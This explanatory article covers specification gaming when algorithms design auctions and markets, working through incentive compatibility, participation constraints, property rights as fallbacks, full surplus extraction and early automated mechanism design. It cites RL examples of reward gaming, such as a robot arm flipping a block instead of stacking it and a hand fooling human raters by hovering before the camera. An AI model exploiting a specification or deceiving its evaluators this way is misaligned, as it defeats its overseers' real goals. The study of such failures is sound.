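# Specification gaming when AI systems design markets and mechanisms

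## What a mechanism designer does and how a specification can be gamed

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules. An auction, a tax schedule and a scheme for sharing the cost of a bridge are all mechanisms. Each turns what people report or do into an outcome, usually with payments attached. Economists worked out such rules by hand for decades, and since 2002 computers have produced them too, first by linear programming, later with neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a numerical reward), and most recently with language models. In every case, someone has to write down what counts as a good rule before the search begins. Sometimes the search returns a rule that meets all the written criteria but that the people who wrote them would never have accepted. Artificial intelligence researchers call this specification gaming.

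### How economists specify a mechanism

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the definition of a mechanism to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960, he described a communication system in which participants send messages and a preset rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. The difficulty is that participants know things the designer doesn't. A farmer, for example, knows how much a shared drainage ditch is worth to the farm, but has a reason to name a lower figure when the bill is about to be split. Economists call this private information the participant's type, and they call what the participant tells the mechanism about it a report, which may be false.

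Messages can take any form, so searching through every possible mechanism for a good one would be hopeless. The revelation principle shows that a designer loses nothing by considering only mechanisms that ask participants for their types and make honesty the best answer. An equilibrium of a mechanism is a pattern of behaviour from which no participant gains by departing alone. Given any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, the designer can build a second mechanism that asks each participant for a type and sends the message that type would have sent in the original. Lying to the second mechanism amounts to sending another type's message in the first, and no participant gains by doing that in equilibrium.

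That makes design a standard maximisation problem, which *Automated Mechanism Design*, a 2025 survey by Curry, Fan and colleagues, sets out as follows. The designer starts from a probability distribution over participants' types and picks two functions, an allocation rule *a* (who gets what) and a payment rule *p* (who pays what), to maximise an objective on average. In an auction the objective is often revenue; elsewhere it might be total welfare, the sum of what the outcome is worth to everyone.

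The constraints come next. Let *v* stand for a participant's true type, *b* for any other report the participant might make, and *w* for everybody else's reports. An honest participant gains the value of the outcome less the payment, or v·a(v, w) − p(v, w). A mechanism is incentive compatible when no participant gains by misreporting, and the condition comes in two strengths. In dominant strategies it requires

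v·a(v, w) − p(v, w) ≥ v·a(b, w) − p(b, w)

for every *v*, *b* and *w*, so honesty is best whatever the others report. Economists also call such a mechanism strategyproof. In Bayes-Nash equilibrium the inequality has to hold only on average over *w*, when the others are truthful. Finally there is the participation constraint, or individual rationality, which requires each participant to do at least as well as under some fallback. Curry and colleagues set the fallback at zero: v·a(v, w) − p(v, w) ≥ 0.

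The objective, the constraints and the assumptions about participants together make up the specification. A designer can rarely satisfy every requirement they would like to include. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy no mechanism can be strategyproof, satisfy the participation constraint and also leave no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. What the designer gives up can matter a good deal to the participants. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a strategyproof way to decide whether to build a project such as a bridge. It is built if the reported values add up to more than the cost, and each person is charged the cost minus the total value everyone else reported. These charges don't generally add up to the cost. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet made them add up by settling for the weaker, Bayesian kind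 of truthfulness. But some people would rather stay out of their mechanism, so, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out, it works only where participation is mandatory.

### A second-price auction with three bidders

Three people, Ada, Ben and Cleo, want the same object. It is worth 10 to Ada, 15 to Ben and 12 to Cleo (the numbers come from a teaching example by Garg in *Networks and Markets*). Under a second-price rule, each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the object is worth to them, Ben wins, pays 12 and gains 3.

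Ben could not do better with a different bid. A bid of 13 or 100 would win the object at the same price, because Cleo's bid sets the price. A bid of 11 would lose the object and the gain of 3. Cleo could win only by bidding above 15, and would then pay 15 for something worth 12 to her. A bidder wants to win exactly when the highest rival bid is below the bidder's own value, and an honest bid always achieves this. This holds whatever the rivals think and whether or not they bid honestly, so the rule is incentive compatible in dominant strategies.

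If the winner instead pays the winning bid, Ben still wins by bidding 15 but gains nothing. A lower bid would raise his profit if he wins but lower his chance of winning, so the best bid depends on what he believes about the other two bidders. Suppose all three know only that each rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. The textbook chapter *Auctions* shows that in equilibrium, each of N bidders bids (N − 1)/N of their true value, which is two-thirds for three bidders. If Ada and Cleo do this, a bid of *x* beats each of them with probability 3x/40 and both with probability (3x/40)², so Ben's expected gain is (15 − x)(3x/40)². As the formula predicts, his best bid is 10, two-thirds of his value, which gives an expected gain of 2.81, compared with 2.52 for a bid of 8 and 2.43 for a bid of 12.

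The three bids are then about 6.7, 10 and 8, and Ben pays 10 instead of the 12 he paid under the second-price rule. But averaged over all the values the bidders might have had, both rules bring the seller 10. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) explains that William Vickrey proved this revenue equivalence in 1961 for bidders who are indifferent to risk and whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the distributions differ, either format can earn more, and the first-price auction can give the object to someone other than the bidder who values it most.

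The example also shows how the two kinds of truthfulness differ. Suppose an auctioneer runs the first-price auction but multiplies every bid by two-thirds before comparing them. Ben can now report 15, because the auctioneer shades his bid for him. Honesty is an equilibrium, as the revelation principle guarantees, but only if two-thirds is the right factor. That requires exactly three bidders, with the assumed spread of values, who are themselves honest. Under the second-price rule, honesty is a bidder's best strategy regardless of how many others there are, how their values are spread or whether they bid honestly.

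A truthful rule can still produce a bad result for the people who adopted it. New Zealand once sold radio spectrum by second-price auction with no reserve (minimum) price. One winner bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000, according to figures reproduced in the economist McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World*. Truthful bidding was safe throughout, but revenue depended on a serious second bidder, and these licences had none.

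### What "gaming" means, and who does it

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI company DeepMind defined the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of stacking the blocks, which is harder, the arm flipped the red one over so that its bottom face was on top.

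A market participant games a rule by finding a response that the rule rewards but its author didn't foresee, much as a student might copy a classmate's homework to get the marks. Incentive compatibility, which Hurwicz introduced in 1972, guards against one form of this, the false report. A designer games a specification by returning a rule that scores well on the objective and meets every constraint but defeats the purpose of having the rule. Incentive compatibility doesn't prevent this, because it limits only what participants can gain by lying. A mechanism that seized Ada's car and gave it to whoever reported the highest value for it could be strategyproof. Automation makes gaming by the designer the more pressing worry, because a program can work through far more candidate rules than an economist would and doesn't reject any as unthinkable.

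A linear program that returns the true optimum of an incomplete objective has made no error of its own, so "gaming" may be an unfair word for what it does. Krakovna and colleagues largely accept that the algorithm is not at fault. They write that an exploited loophole is a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, since it shows the algorithm can find novel ways to reach the stated goal. It is a problem for someone who wants the blocks stacked, but even then they attribute it to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". They also concede that no objective test separates the flipped block from Move 37, the pivotal move with which the Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts.

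So "gaming" is best taken to describe how a result relates to a purpose, without implying a motive. The word is still useful, because the result depends on the strength of the algorithm as well as the fault in the specification. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may exploit a slight misspecification that a poorer one would never find. An objective can therefore be used for years without harm until somebody runs a stronger search on it.

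### Three ways a specification falls short

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer writes down), and the revealed specification (what the system does). In their office example, managers want staff to understand a topic, so they require everyone to attend a yearly training session, and staff attend but mostly ignore it.

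A specification for a mechanism can fail to capture what its writer wants in three ways. It may omit a norm, include a constraint that relies on a bad measurement, or assume that participants behave differently from how they really do.

An omitted norm is a rule that people expect to hold but that is missing from the specification. On 9 April 2017, United Airlines wanted seats on a full flight in Chicago for crew members it had booked at the last minute. Fox Business' *How United selects passengers for involuntary bumping* describes the airline's written, automated procedure for choosing whom to bump. The procedure selected passengers without an assigned seat first, then those who had paid the lowest fare, and used check-in time to break ties. It exempted unaccompanied minors and people with disabilities. But this time the passengers were already sitting on the plane. When one of them, David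 Dao, would not leave, security officers dragged him off and injured him.

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2017) found that United had properly established its selection criteria and that they did not discriminate. It also found two violations: United had at first paid one passenger too little, and it had not given Dao and his wife the required written notice. The department could not determine whether United had given the couple the chance to travel separately after another passenger volunteered. It took no enforcement action. The federal rule on oversold flights didn't cover the removal of seated passengers. The Congressional Research Service's *Airline Passenger Denied Boarding* explains that this was because airlines nearly always resolve these problems at the gate.

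Almost everyone who saw the footage believed that a seated passenger keeps the seat, but nobody had written that rule down. Three weeks later, in *Oversight of U.S. Airline Customer Service*, United's chief executive, Munoz (2017), told Congress that the airline would no longer make seated customers give up their seats unless safety or security was at risk, and would pay volunteers up to $10,000. The norm eventually became law when the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Oversales and Domestic Baggage* barred airlines from bumping passengers against their will once staff had collected or scanned their boarding passes.

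A mismeasured constraint is harder to spot because the constraint does appear in the specification. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2021) describes a Boeing 737 that left Birmingham for Mallorca in July 2020 weighing 1,244 kg more than its load sheet showed. Airlines estimate passengers' weight from standard figures, 69 kg for a woman and 35 kg for a child. After a software upgrade, the check-in system classed anyone with the title "Miss" as a child, which was the usage in the country where the programmers worked. It counted 38 women on this flight as children. The crew noticed that the load sheet listed 65 children where the flight plan had 29, but the commander thought the number high but plausible. The error did not compromise safety, because the thrust they used was just above what the true weight required.

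Nobody was optimising the passenger list on that flight, but a program choosing passengers to fill the plane up to its weight limit would have favoured women titled "Miss", each of whom seemed to save 34 kg. A small measuring error matters more under optimisation than it does at random because the search favours options where the measurement is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case where the faulty measurements came from people, who judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera. Some neural networks that learn auctions have a similar weakness, because their training enforces truthfulness only through an estimate of regret, the most a participant could gain by misreporting.

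The third shortfall is a mistaken participant model, in which simulated or assumed participants respond to the rules differently from real ones. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing litter to its handler. The scheme makes sense if a dolphin hands over whatever litter it finds. This dolphin kept its litter in a corner of the habitat and tore off small pieces to exchange for fish, one at a time. The dolphin gamed the rule, but the mistake was the handler's assumption about how dolphins behave. A human handler can watch the animal and revise the scheme. A program that tests its rules only on simulated dolphins, all of which deliver litter whole, will give paying by the piece an excellent score.

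Some cases fit under more than one heading. The New Zealand spectrum sale could count as a mistaken participant model, because the design relied on competition that did not occur, or as an omission, because it lacked a minimum price that any private seller would have thought to set.

### Where ownership enters the mathematics

When computers design markets, the specification often omits respect for what people already own. A property right here means a claim to keep something, use it or refuse to sell it. Mechanism design represents such a claim, if at all, through the fallback in the participation constraint. Segal and Whinston's *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* (2016) describes property rights as an "initial default position" from which people may go on to bargain. The mechanism has to give each participant at least what they would get from that default.

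Suppose the object in the auction belonged to Ada all along, but the organiser runs the second-price auction anyway and keeps the money. Ben gets the object because he values it most, and all three bidders can safely bid their true values. Ada ends with a gain of zero, which satisfies a participation constraint whose fallback is zero, even though she has lost something worth 10 to her. If her fallback is what the object is worth to her, the same outcome violates the constraint, and any mechanism that satisfies it must leave her with the object or something she values at least as much.

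Zero is a sensible fallback for a bidder who starts with nothing. It is much less obviously right for a spouse in a divorce settlement, an early example in automated mechanism design. The correct figure for Ada is private information. If the designer uses an assessor's estimate, Ada's right to refuse becomes only a right to compensation at a price someone else has chosen.

A designer can also set the fallback anywhere between full ownership and no right at all. *A mechanism-design approach to property rights* (Dworczak and Muir, 2023) treats a right as the set of outcomes its holder can insist on. Full ownership lets the holder keep the object, while a weaker right lets the holder keep it only by paying a price agreed in advance. The weaker right is equivalent to full ownership if the price is zero, and to no right if the price is high enough.

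Strong fallbacks can block useful changes, so a designer who is free to leave them out will often score better without them. French villages once needed unanimous consent to enclose open fields or drain marshes, while English villages did not and made such decisions much earlier. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that this may partly explain why farm productivity grew faster in England between 1600 and 1800. If a program were told to maximise the harvest, with no participation constraint, nothing in its specification would favour keeping the French villagers' veto.

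## Ownership as a constraint in economic theory

Well before computers designed any mechanisms, economists knew that a right to refuse a trade can make a market less efficient. By 1983 they could calculate the exact loss for the smallest possible market, which has one owner of an object and one potential buyer.

### One seller and one buyer

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, assume that a seller and a buyer each know their own value for an object but not the other's. The two values are drawn independently from overlapping ranges, so neither trader can tell in advance whether a sale makes sense. An efficient mechanism transfers the object exactly when the buyer values it more. They proved that no mechanism can be efficient, make honesty at least a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, leave both traders willing to take part, and run without outside money.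 By the revelation principle, this result covers haggling, sealed bids and every other way for two people to settle on a price.

This result relies on a mild participation constraint. A trader who knows their own value, but not yet the other trader's, must expect to do no worse on average than without a sale. The mechanism may still leave that trader worse off in some cases.

Suppose both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer values the object more in half of all cases, and the gap then averages 1/3, so efficient trade is worth 1/6 on average. The expected-externality mechanism, which d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published in 1979, achieves this full gain. It charges people for the average effect of their reports on others. In this case, whoever reports the higher value gets the object and pays the other trader half the difference between the squares of the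 two reports. If the seller reports 0.4 and the buyer 0.8, the buyer gets the object and pays 0.24. If the seller reports 0.8 and the buyer 0.4, the seller keeps the object and pays the buyer 0.24.

A trader with value *v* who reports *r* to an honest opponent gets the object with probability *r* and pays *r*²/2 − 1/6 on average. The trader's expected payoff is *vr* − *r*²/2 + 1/6, which is highest when *r* = *v*, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. Every payment goes from one trader to the other, so the budget balances.

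A seller who values the object at 1 never sells it, yet pays the buyer 1/3 on average to keep it. Every seller with a value above about 0.18 expects to lose by taking part. The formula treats the two traders identically and does not account for the fact that one of them already owned the object.

Having the buyer pay the seller a fixed sum at the start, whatever they go on to report, would not fix the mechanism. The sum doesn't change anyone's best report, but a seller who values the object at 1 needs at least 1/3 to break even. A buyer who values it at 0 gets nothing from the mechanism except the seller's payments, which average 1/6, so will pay no more than 1/6. The shortfall of 1/6 is the outside subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate. No other set of payments avoids it, because truthfulness and efficiency together determine each trader's average payment, apart from a fixed sum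 of this kind.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile sales cannot happen. The best rule that both traders will accept transfers the object only if the buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4. A gap of size *d* has probability density 1 − d, so the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of the 1/6 that the traders would gain if every worthwhile sale happened. The traders can achieve this with a familiar procedure in which both name a price at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller names two-thirds of their value plus 1/4, and the buyer names two-thirds of theirs plus 1/12. With values of 0.4 and 0.6, the seller asks for 0.52 and the buyer offers 0.48, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.5.

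Simpler rules lose somewhat more. If an outsider posts a price of 1/2 and the object is sold only when both traders accept it, the average gain is 1/8. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price secures at least half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median value is below the buyer's. According to Myerson and Satterthwaite, a broker who controls the deal and wants only profit does best by allowing a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2.

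| Rule | When the object changes hands | Average total gain | Money from outside | Are both traders always willing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade with a subsidy | Buyer's value is higher | 1/6 | 1/6 | Yes |
| Expected externality | Buyer's value is higher | 1/6 | None | No |
| Best voluntary rule | Buyer's value is higher by 1/4 or more | 9/64 | None | Yes |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Seller's value is below 1/2 and buyer's above | 1/8 | None | Yes |
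| Broker's most profitable rule | Buyer's value is higher by 1/2 or more | 1/12, half of it for the broker | None | Yes |

A designer scored on total gain and required to balance the budget will prefer the expected-externality mechanism to the best voluntary rule, since 1/6 is more than 9/64. An economist who reads the 1979 scheme can see that it gives up voluntary participation in exchange, but the score reflects only the higher gain. The score also doesn't depend on how losses are divided between the two traders, because payments between them cancel out. It would stay at 1/6 even if the designer added a fixed payment to the buyer that ruined the seller.

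The theorem can fail when traders have only finitely many possible values. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a posted price of 2 is efficient and voluntary. The impossibility returns if the values in between have even a small chance of occurring. Curry and colleagues explain that automated design programs based on linear programming typically work from a finite list of types. Such a program can therefore find an efficient and voluntary mechanism that exists only because the list is coarse. The theorem also assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a trader whatever else they have. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and find cases in which efficient trade is possible.

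### Owners who hold shares

Whether ownership prevents efficiency can depend on how the shares are divided. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) consider people who own something together and want one of them to end up with it, such as a divorcing couple with a house or heirs with a farm. Each partner's value is private and drawn independently from the same distribution. Whatever that distribution is, a partnership with equal shares can always be dissolved efficiently with every partner taking part willingly. This is never possible if one person owns the whole asset. A jointly owned painting was later one of the first problems in automated mechanism design.

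The difference comes from each owner's incentive to lie. A sole owner can only sell, and so wants to overstate how much they value what they are giving up. An equal partner doesn't know whether they will end up buying or selling, and overstating their value would get them a better price if they sell but a worse one if they buy. The partner who gains least from taking part has a middling value, expects on average to be neither a net buyer nor a net seller, and so has no reason to lie in either direction.

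The payment rule that harmed the sole owner works for two equal partners. With values again spread evenly between 0 and 1, a half-owner with value *v* starts with something worth v/2 and expects v²/2 + 1/6 from the mechanism. The gain is smallest when *v* is 1/2, where it is 1/24, so every half-owner is better off. The same formula produces the same total gain of 1/6 in both cases, but it leaves some sole owners worse off by as much as 1/3. Whether it is acceptable therefore depends on who owned what beforehand.

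Unequal partners need a side payment. If one of two partners owns three-quarters, a payment of 1/8 from the smaller partner before the bidding is enough to make both willing to take part. For two partners with evenly spread values, Cramton and colleagues find that such payments work until the larger share reaches about 79%. With twenty partners, the limit is 82%.

An ordinary auction whose proceeds the partners split equally works for a narrower range of ownership shares. It fails when one of two partners owns more than 57.7%, or when one of twenty owns more than 5.54%, just above an equal share of 5%. Splitting the proceeds equally regardless of ownership leaves large shareholders "in effect, dispossessed".

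William Samuelson had missed this problem in an earlier study. He required only that partners prefer the procedure to losing their shares, whereas Cramton and colleagues require that partners prefer it to keeping their shares. Samuelson's test is a participation constraint with a fallback of zero, like the one that would let an auctioneer sell Ada's property and keep the money.

The paper's original motivation was a proposal by the American communications regulator to hand out cellular telephone licences by lottery. An applicant with a one-in-*n* chance of winning in effect owns an equal share of the licence. Cramton and colleagues advised the applicants to join together and bid among themselves before the draw, because once the lottery had produced a single owner, no resale market could guarantee that the licence would go to whoever valued it most.

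These results assume that each partner's value for the asset doesn't depend on what the other partners know. Moldovanu (2002) finds in *How to Dissolve a Partnership* that when it does, differences in information also become a major obstacle. But where the conditions for dissolution hold, a designer gains no efficiency by dropping the participation constraint.

### Taking the whole gain from willing bidders

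A participation constraint can also be correctly written and satisfied and still protect people very little. In *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist*, Crémer and McLean (1985) gave conditions under which a seller can capture everything buyers stand to gain from a sale. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), they worked out when a seller can earn as much from an auction as if they knew every bidder's value. The method requires bidders' values to be correlated, so that each bidder's value gives some information about the others'.

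Two bidders compete for an object that is worth either 10 or 25 to each of them. Both values are equally likely, but a bidder has an 80% chance of facing a rival with the same value. The seller knows these odds and runs a second-price auction. Bidders with a value of 10 never make a profit. Bidders with a value of 25 make 15 when the rival's value is 10, which happens 20% of the time, so they gain 3 on average.

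The seller now makes everyone who enters accept a side bet. Each bidder collects 1 if the rival reports 10 and pays 4 if the rival reports 25. For a bidder with a value of 10, the bet is fair:

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0

For a bidder with a value of 25, it loses exactly what the auction was worth:

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3

Each bidder's bet depends only on what the rival reports, so bidders can't affect their own bets and still do best by bidding honestly. They all expect to break even, which satisfies a participation constraint that assumes they get zero if they stay out. The seller's average revenue rises from 16 to 19, which is the object's average value to the bidder who wants it most.

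With more than two types, the seller can offer a menu of bets. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, explains how to set the terms so that each type breaks even on the bet meant for it and expects to lose on any other. This is possible when no type's beliefs about its rivals are a weighted average of other types' beliefs, a condition that nearly all correlated distributions meet.

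Hardly anyone sells things this way. Amarante reports that Crémer himself said that he wouldn't use such an auction if he had a good to sell, and that the puzzle was to understand why. Economists have since proposed several constraints that the original specification lacked.

Amarante credits the economist Jacques Robert with showing that either limited liability or risk aversion defeats full extraction. Limited liability caps what a bidder can be made to pay, but the bets have to grow as the correlation weakens. If the chance of a matching rival falls from 80% to 51%, each bidder in the example must stand to collect about 180 or pay about 187, over an object worth at most 25. Risk-averse bidders won't accept even a fair bet without compensation. Crémer thought the size of the payments could not fully explain why sellers use ordinary auctions, because they use them even where correlation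 is high.

The bets can also fail if the designer misjudges what bidders believe. If bidders think the chance of a matching rival is 70%, a bidder with a value of 10 expects to lose 0.5 and stays away. If they think it is 90%, a bidder with a value of 25 expects to lose 2. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) traces the result to assumptions about how beliefs relate to preferences. If two bidders value the object differently but hold the same beliefs about their rivals, no bet can distinguish them. Obara (2003) adds that extraction can fail when bidders' own actions, such as paying to learn more about the object, change the distribution of types.

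A designer can also benefit from traders' wrong beliefs. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, Crawford (2015) considers the same seller and buyer but assumes that they reason only a few steps ahead about each other. The best mechanisms then include what he calls "tacit exploitation of predictably incorrect beliefs". A constraint that only requires traders to expect a gain doesn't protect those whose expectations are wrong.

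Two versions of the participation constraint are called "individual rationality", and the choice between them makes a large difference here. In Crémer and McLean's version, a bidder who doesn't yet know the rival's report must not expect to lose money. The version in Curry and colleagues' survey must hold for every combination of reports. This rules out the side bets, because a bidder with a value of 10 who faces a rival with a value of 25 doesn't get the object and still pays 4.

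Full extraction is close to specification gaming, though theorists found it while studying what their own model allowed. They derived the optimal mechanism for a stated objective and constraints, and its inventor would not use it. Many in the field took this as evidence against the specification. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny, who extended the result to a continuous range of types, concluded that it made the standard theory of mechanism design a doubtful guide to how real institutions are designed.

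### Whether a designer may choose the rights

Adding a fallback to a specification does not settle where the fallback comes from. One answer is that ownership is a fact about the past which a designer has to respect. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that people are entitled to what they acquired justly or received by voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it, and that past injustices call for repair. On this view, whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about, not on how much each person holds. Nozick also held that rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal and are not themselves a quantity to maximise.

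His best-known argument starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks ideal. A million people each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, and the distribution is no longer ideal, though nobody has done anything wrong. Keeping it ideal would require constant interference with what people do with their own property. On this view, a seller who turns down a good price is within their rights, so a designer should not try to recover the difference between 1/6 and 9/64.

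The participation constraint captures only part of this. It starts from present holdings, so a stolen car counts the same as a purchased one. It also replaces consent with a calculation that the owner would consent, and the calculation may be wrong.

The other answer is that legislatures and courts decide what ownership includes, so they can choose rules that work well. Segal and Whinston ask which default makes later bargaining work best. If one of two people must own an object outright, the subsidy needed for efficient trade is smallest when the person with the higher average value owns it. A liability rule, which lets one person take the object without asking if they pay damages, reduces the subsidy further. The subsidy is smallest when the damages equal the other person's average value. With both values spread evenly between 0 and 1, damages of 1/2 reduce the necessary subsidy from 1/6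 to 1/24. However, a person who values the object at 0.9 can lose it and receive only 0.5.

Weakening a right does not always help, however. Segal and Whinston find that, without a subsidy, damages set very close to either end of the range produce less total gain than full ownership.

Other work in this tradition also treats the owner's position as adjustable. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, looks for ownership structures that make public projects possible, including some that slightly coerce people into taking part. Bar-Gill and Persico (2016), in *Exchange Efficiency with Weak Ownership Rights*, argue that exchange can be efficient even when anyone may take an asset for very low compensation, subject to conditions on how the level of protection varies. If they are right, efficient exchange alone gives little reason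 to protect owners strongly. Optimal tax theory goes further and gives taxpayers no right to refuse.

Dworczak and Muir give a reason for rights that doesn't depend on history. In their model, a designer first chooses what rights a person will have over a resource, and the person then decides whether to invest in it. Later a different party, the principal, picks the trading mechanism, which has to respect those rights but may otherwise serve the principal's ends. A person with no rights may not invest, for fear that the principal will take the proceeds, but if the person has full ownership, the resource may stay with them even when someone else has a better use for it.

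The best compromise needs at most two kinds of right. One is an option to own, which lets the holder keep the resource by paying a preset price. The other is a cash payment or a claim to part of the resource, and it is necessary only when investing is expensive enough. For radio spectrum, the best compromise is usually a renewable lease.

The two views conflict when the principal is benevolent. Dworczak and Muir show that if the designer and the principal both want only efficiency, and investment affects only the resource's private value, the best policy is to give the holder no rights. Nozick would say that the principal's good intentions don't affect the holder's rights. His position has difficulties too, since it must explain how anyone first came to own land or spectrum, and it lets a single owner block a project that would benefit thousands. But rights offer little security if a designer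 can recalculate them whenever the model changes, and in Dworczak and Muir's model the reason for granting rights was to provide security.

The disagreement may matter less in practice than it appears to. Dworczak and Muir's case for rights depends on a gap between what the designer wants and what the principal will pursue. Anyone who gives a program an objective that only approximates what they want creates a similar gap, so they have reason to write the owners' fallbacks into the specification as constraints, even if they consider ownership only a useful convention.

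## The first mechanisms designed by computer, 2002 to 2004

In 2002, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* that computers should design mechanisms. Economists had looked for general rules, such as the second-price auction, that work across a whole class of settings. Conitzer and Sandholm suggested computing the best rule for each setting separately, which they called automated mechanism design.

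Designing mechanisms by computer was attractive partly because it might get around impossibility theorems. These show that no mechanism works for every set of preferences, but a mechanism built for one group doesn't have to work for any other. A few researchers had already used computers to tune a single parameter of an auction. According to Conitzer's doctoral thesis, *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation* (2006), they judged each version by the behavior of simulated traders that evolved alongside it. The new method searched all possible mechanisms for a setting and made truthfulness a constraint.

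### Mechanism design as a linear program

The designer supplies a finite list of possible outcomes and a finite list of each participant's possible types. The designer also supplies a prior *P*, which gives the probability of each combination of types, a utility *u*(*v*, *o*), which gives the value of outcome *o* to a participant of type *v*, and an objective *g*. The program then fills in a table that gives the probability of each outcome and each participant's payment for every combination of reported types.

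Let x(o | v, w) be the probability of outcome *o* when one participant reports *v* and the others report *w*, and let p(v, w) be that participant's payment. The program maximises

Σ P(v, w) Σ x(o | v, w) g(v, w, o)

where the first sum runs over combinations of types and the second over outcomes. A designer who wants revenue adds the payments to this expression. For every participant, and for all *v*, *b* and *w*, the table must satisfy a truthfulness constraint,

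Σ x(o | v, w) u(v, o) − p(v, w) ≥ Σ x(o | b, w) u(v, o) − p(b, w)

and, if the designer includes one, a participation constraint,

Σ x(o | v, w) u(v, o) − p(v, w) ≥ 0.

The probabilities for each combination of reports must also add up to 1. This version makes honesty a dominant strategy. To make honesty a Bayes-Nash equilibrium instead, the designer averages both sides of the truthfulness constraint over *w*. The only unknowns are the probabilities and payments, and they are never multiplied together, so the problem is a linear program that off-the-shelf software can solve.

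If the designer rules out lotteries, every probability has to be 0 or 1, and the problem becomes much harder. Choosing an outcome for one combination of reports restricts the choices for others, since a participant might lie to obtain that outcome. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best deterministic mechanism without payments is NP-complete, even for two participants. A method that always solved one NP-complete problem quickly could be adapted to solve all of them quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that any such method exists.

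Conitzer and Sandholm's proof encodes a known hard puzzle as a design problem. The puzzle starts with a network of points, some of them joined by lines, and the task is to find a set of a given size in which no two points are joined. In the design problem, each of the two participants has one possible type per point. When both report the same point, the mechanism can choose a generous outcome, worth 2 to each of them, or a modest one, worth 1. The other utilities are set so that if two joined points both had generous outcomes, a participant would gain by reporting the wrong point. Maximising welfare therefore means finding the largest set of unjoined points.

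Lotteries remove this difficulty because any weighted mixture of two acceptable mechanisms is also acceptable, so the program can move gradually from one to the other. For a fixed number of participants, solving time then grows only polynomially with the number of types and outcomes.

Lotteries can also improve the result. In an example from the 2002 paper, one participant is equally likely to be of type A, who values three outcomes at 1, 2 and 0, or type B, who values them at 8, 2 and 0. A second participant, whose type everyone knows, values them at 0, 0 and 4. Ideally the mechanism would choose the first outcome for B and the third for A, but A would then claim to be B, to get 1 instead of 0. The best deterministic mechanism chooses the second outcome for A instead, and the two participants' combined value averages 5. A coin toss between the second and third outcomes is worth 1 to A, just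 enough to remove the reason to lie, and raises the average to 5.5.

However, people may refuse to let a lottery decide their affairs. In *Open problem*, a note he first wrote in 2015, Conitzer (2026) observes that many real applications would rule out lotteries. He leaves open whether there is a fast method for finding the best deterministic mechanism when payments must balance exactly.

The early programs could handle only small problems. With four outcomes and four types per participant, going from two participants to five raised the time needed to find the best deterministic, strategyproof mechanism from 0.02 seconds to almost 12 minutes. When the mechanism could use lotteries, five participants took 48 seconds. Adding a participation constraint made almost no difference to these times, so computing time was no reason to leave one out. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) write in *An Interpretable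 Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* that the method scales poorly and that its answer may be a "giant inscrutable table of numbers".

### An auction and a bridge

The program soon matched some well-known work. When asked for the most profitable auction of one object between two bidders, each of whose values was equally likely to be any of five numbers from 0 to 1, it designed one that sold to the higher bidder unless both bids were below 0.5. This is effectively the auction that Roger Myerson derived in 1981. For one small sale of two items, a type of problem with no known general solution, it found a mechanism with average revenue of 3.94, compared with 2.69 for the standard generalisation of the second-price auction.

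The program also designed a mechanism for two people deciding whether to build a bridge that costs 6. The first values it at 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise at 1, and the second values it at 11 with probability 0.4 and otherwise at 2. The mechanism builds the bridge exactly when their combined value exceeds its cost, collects exactly that cost, never charges either person more than the bridge is worth to them, and makes truthful reporting a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. An impossibility theorem shows that no mechanism can do all this for preferences in general.

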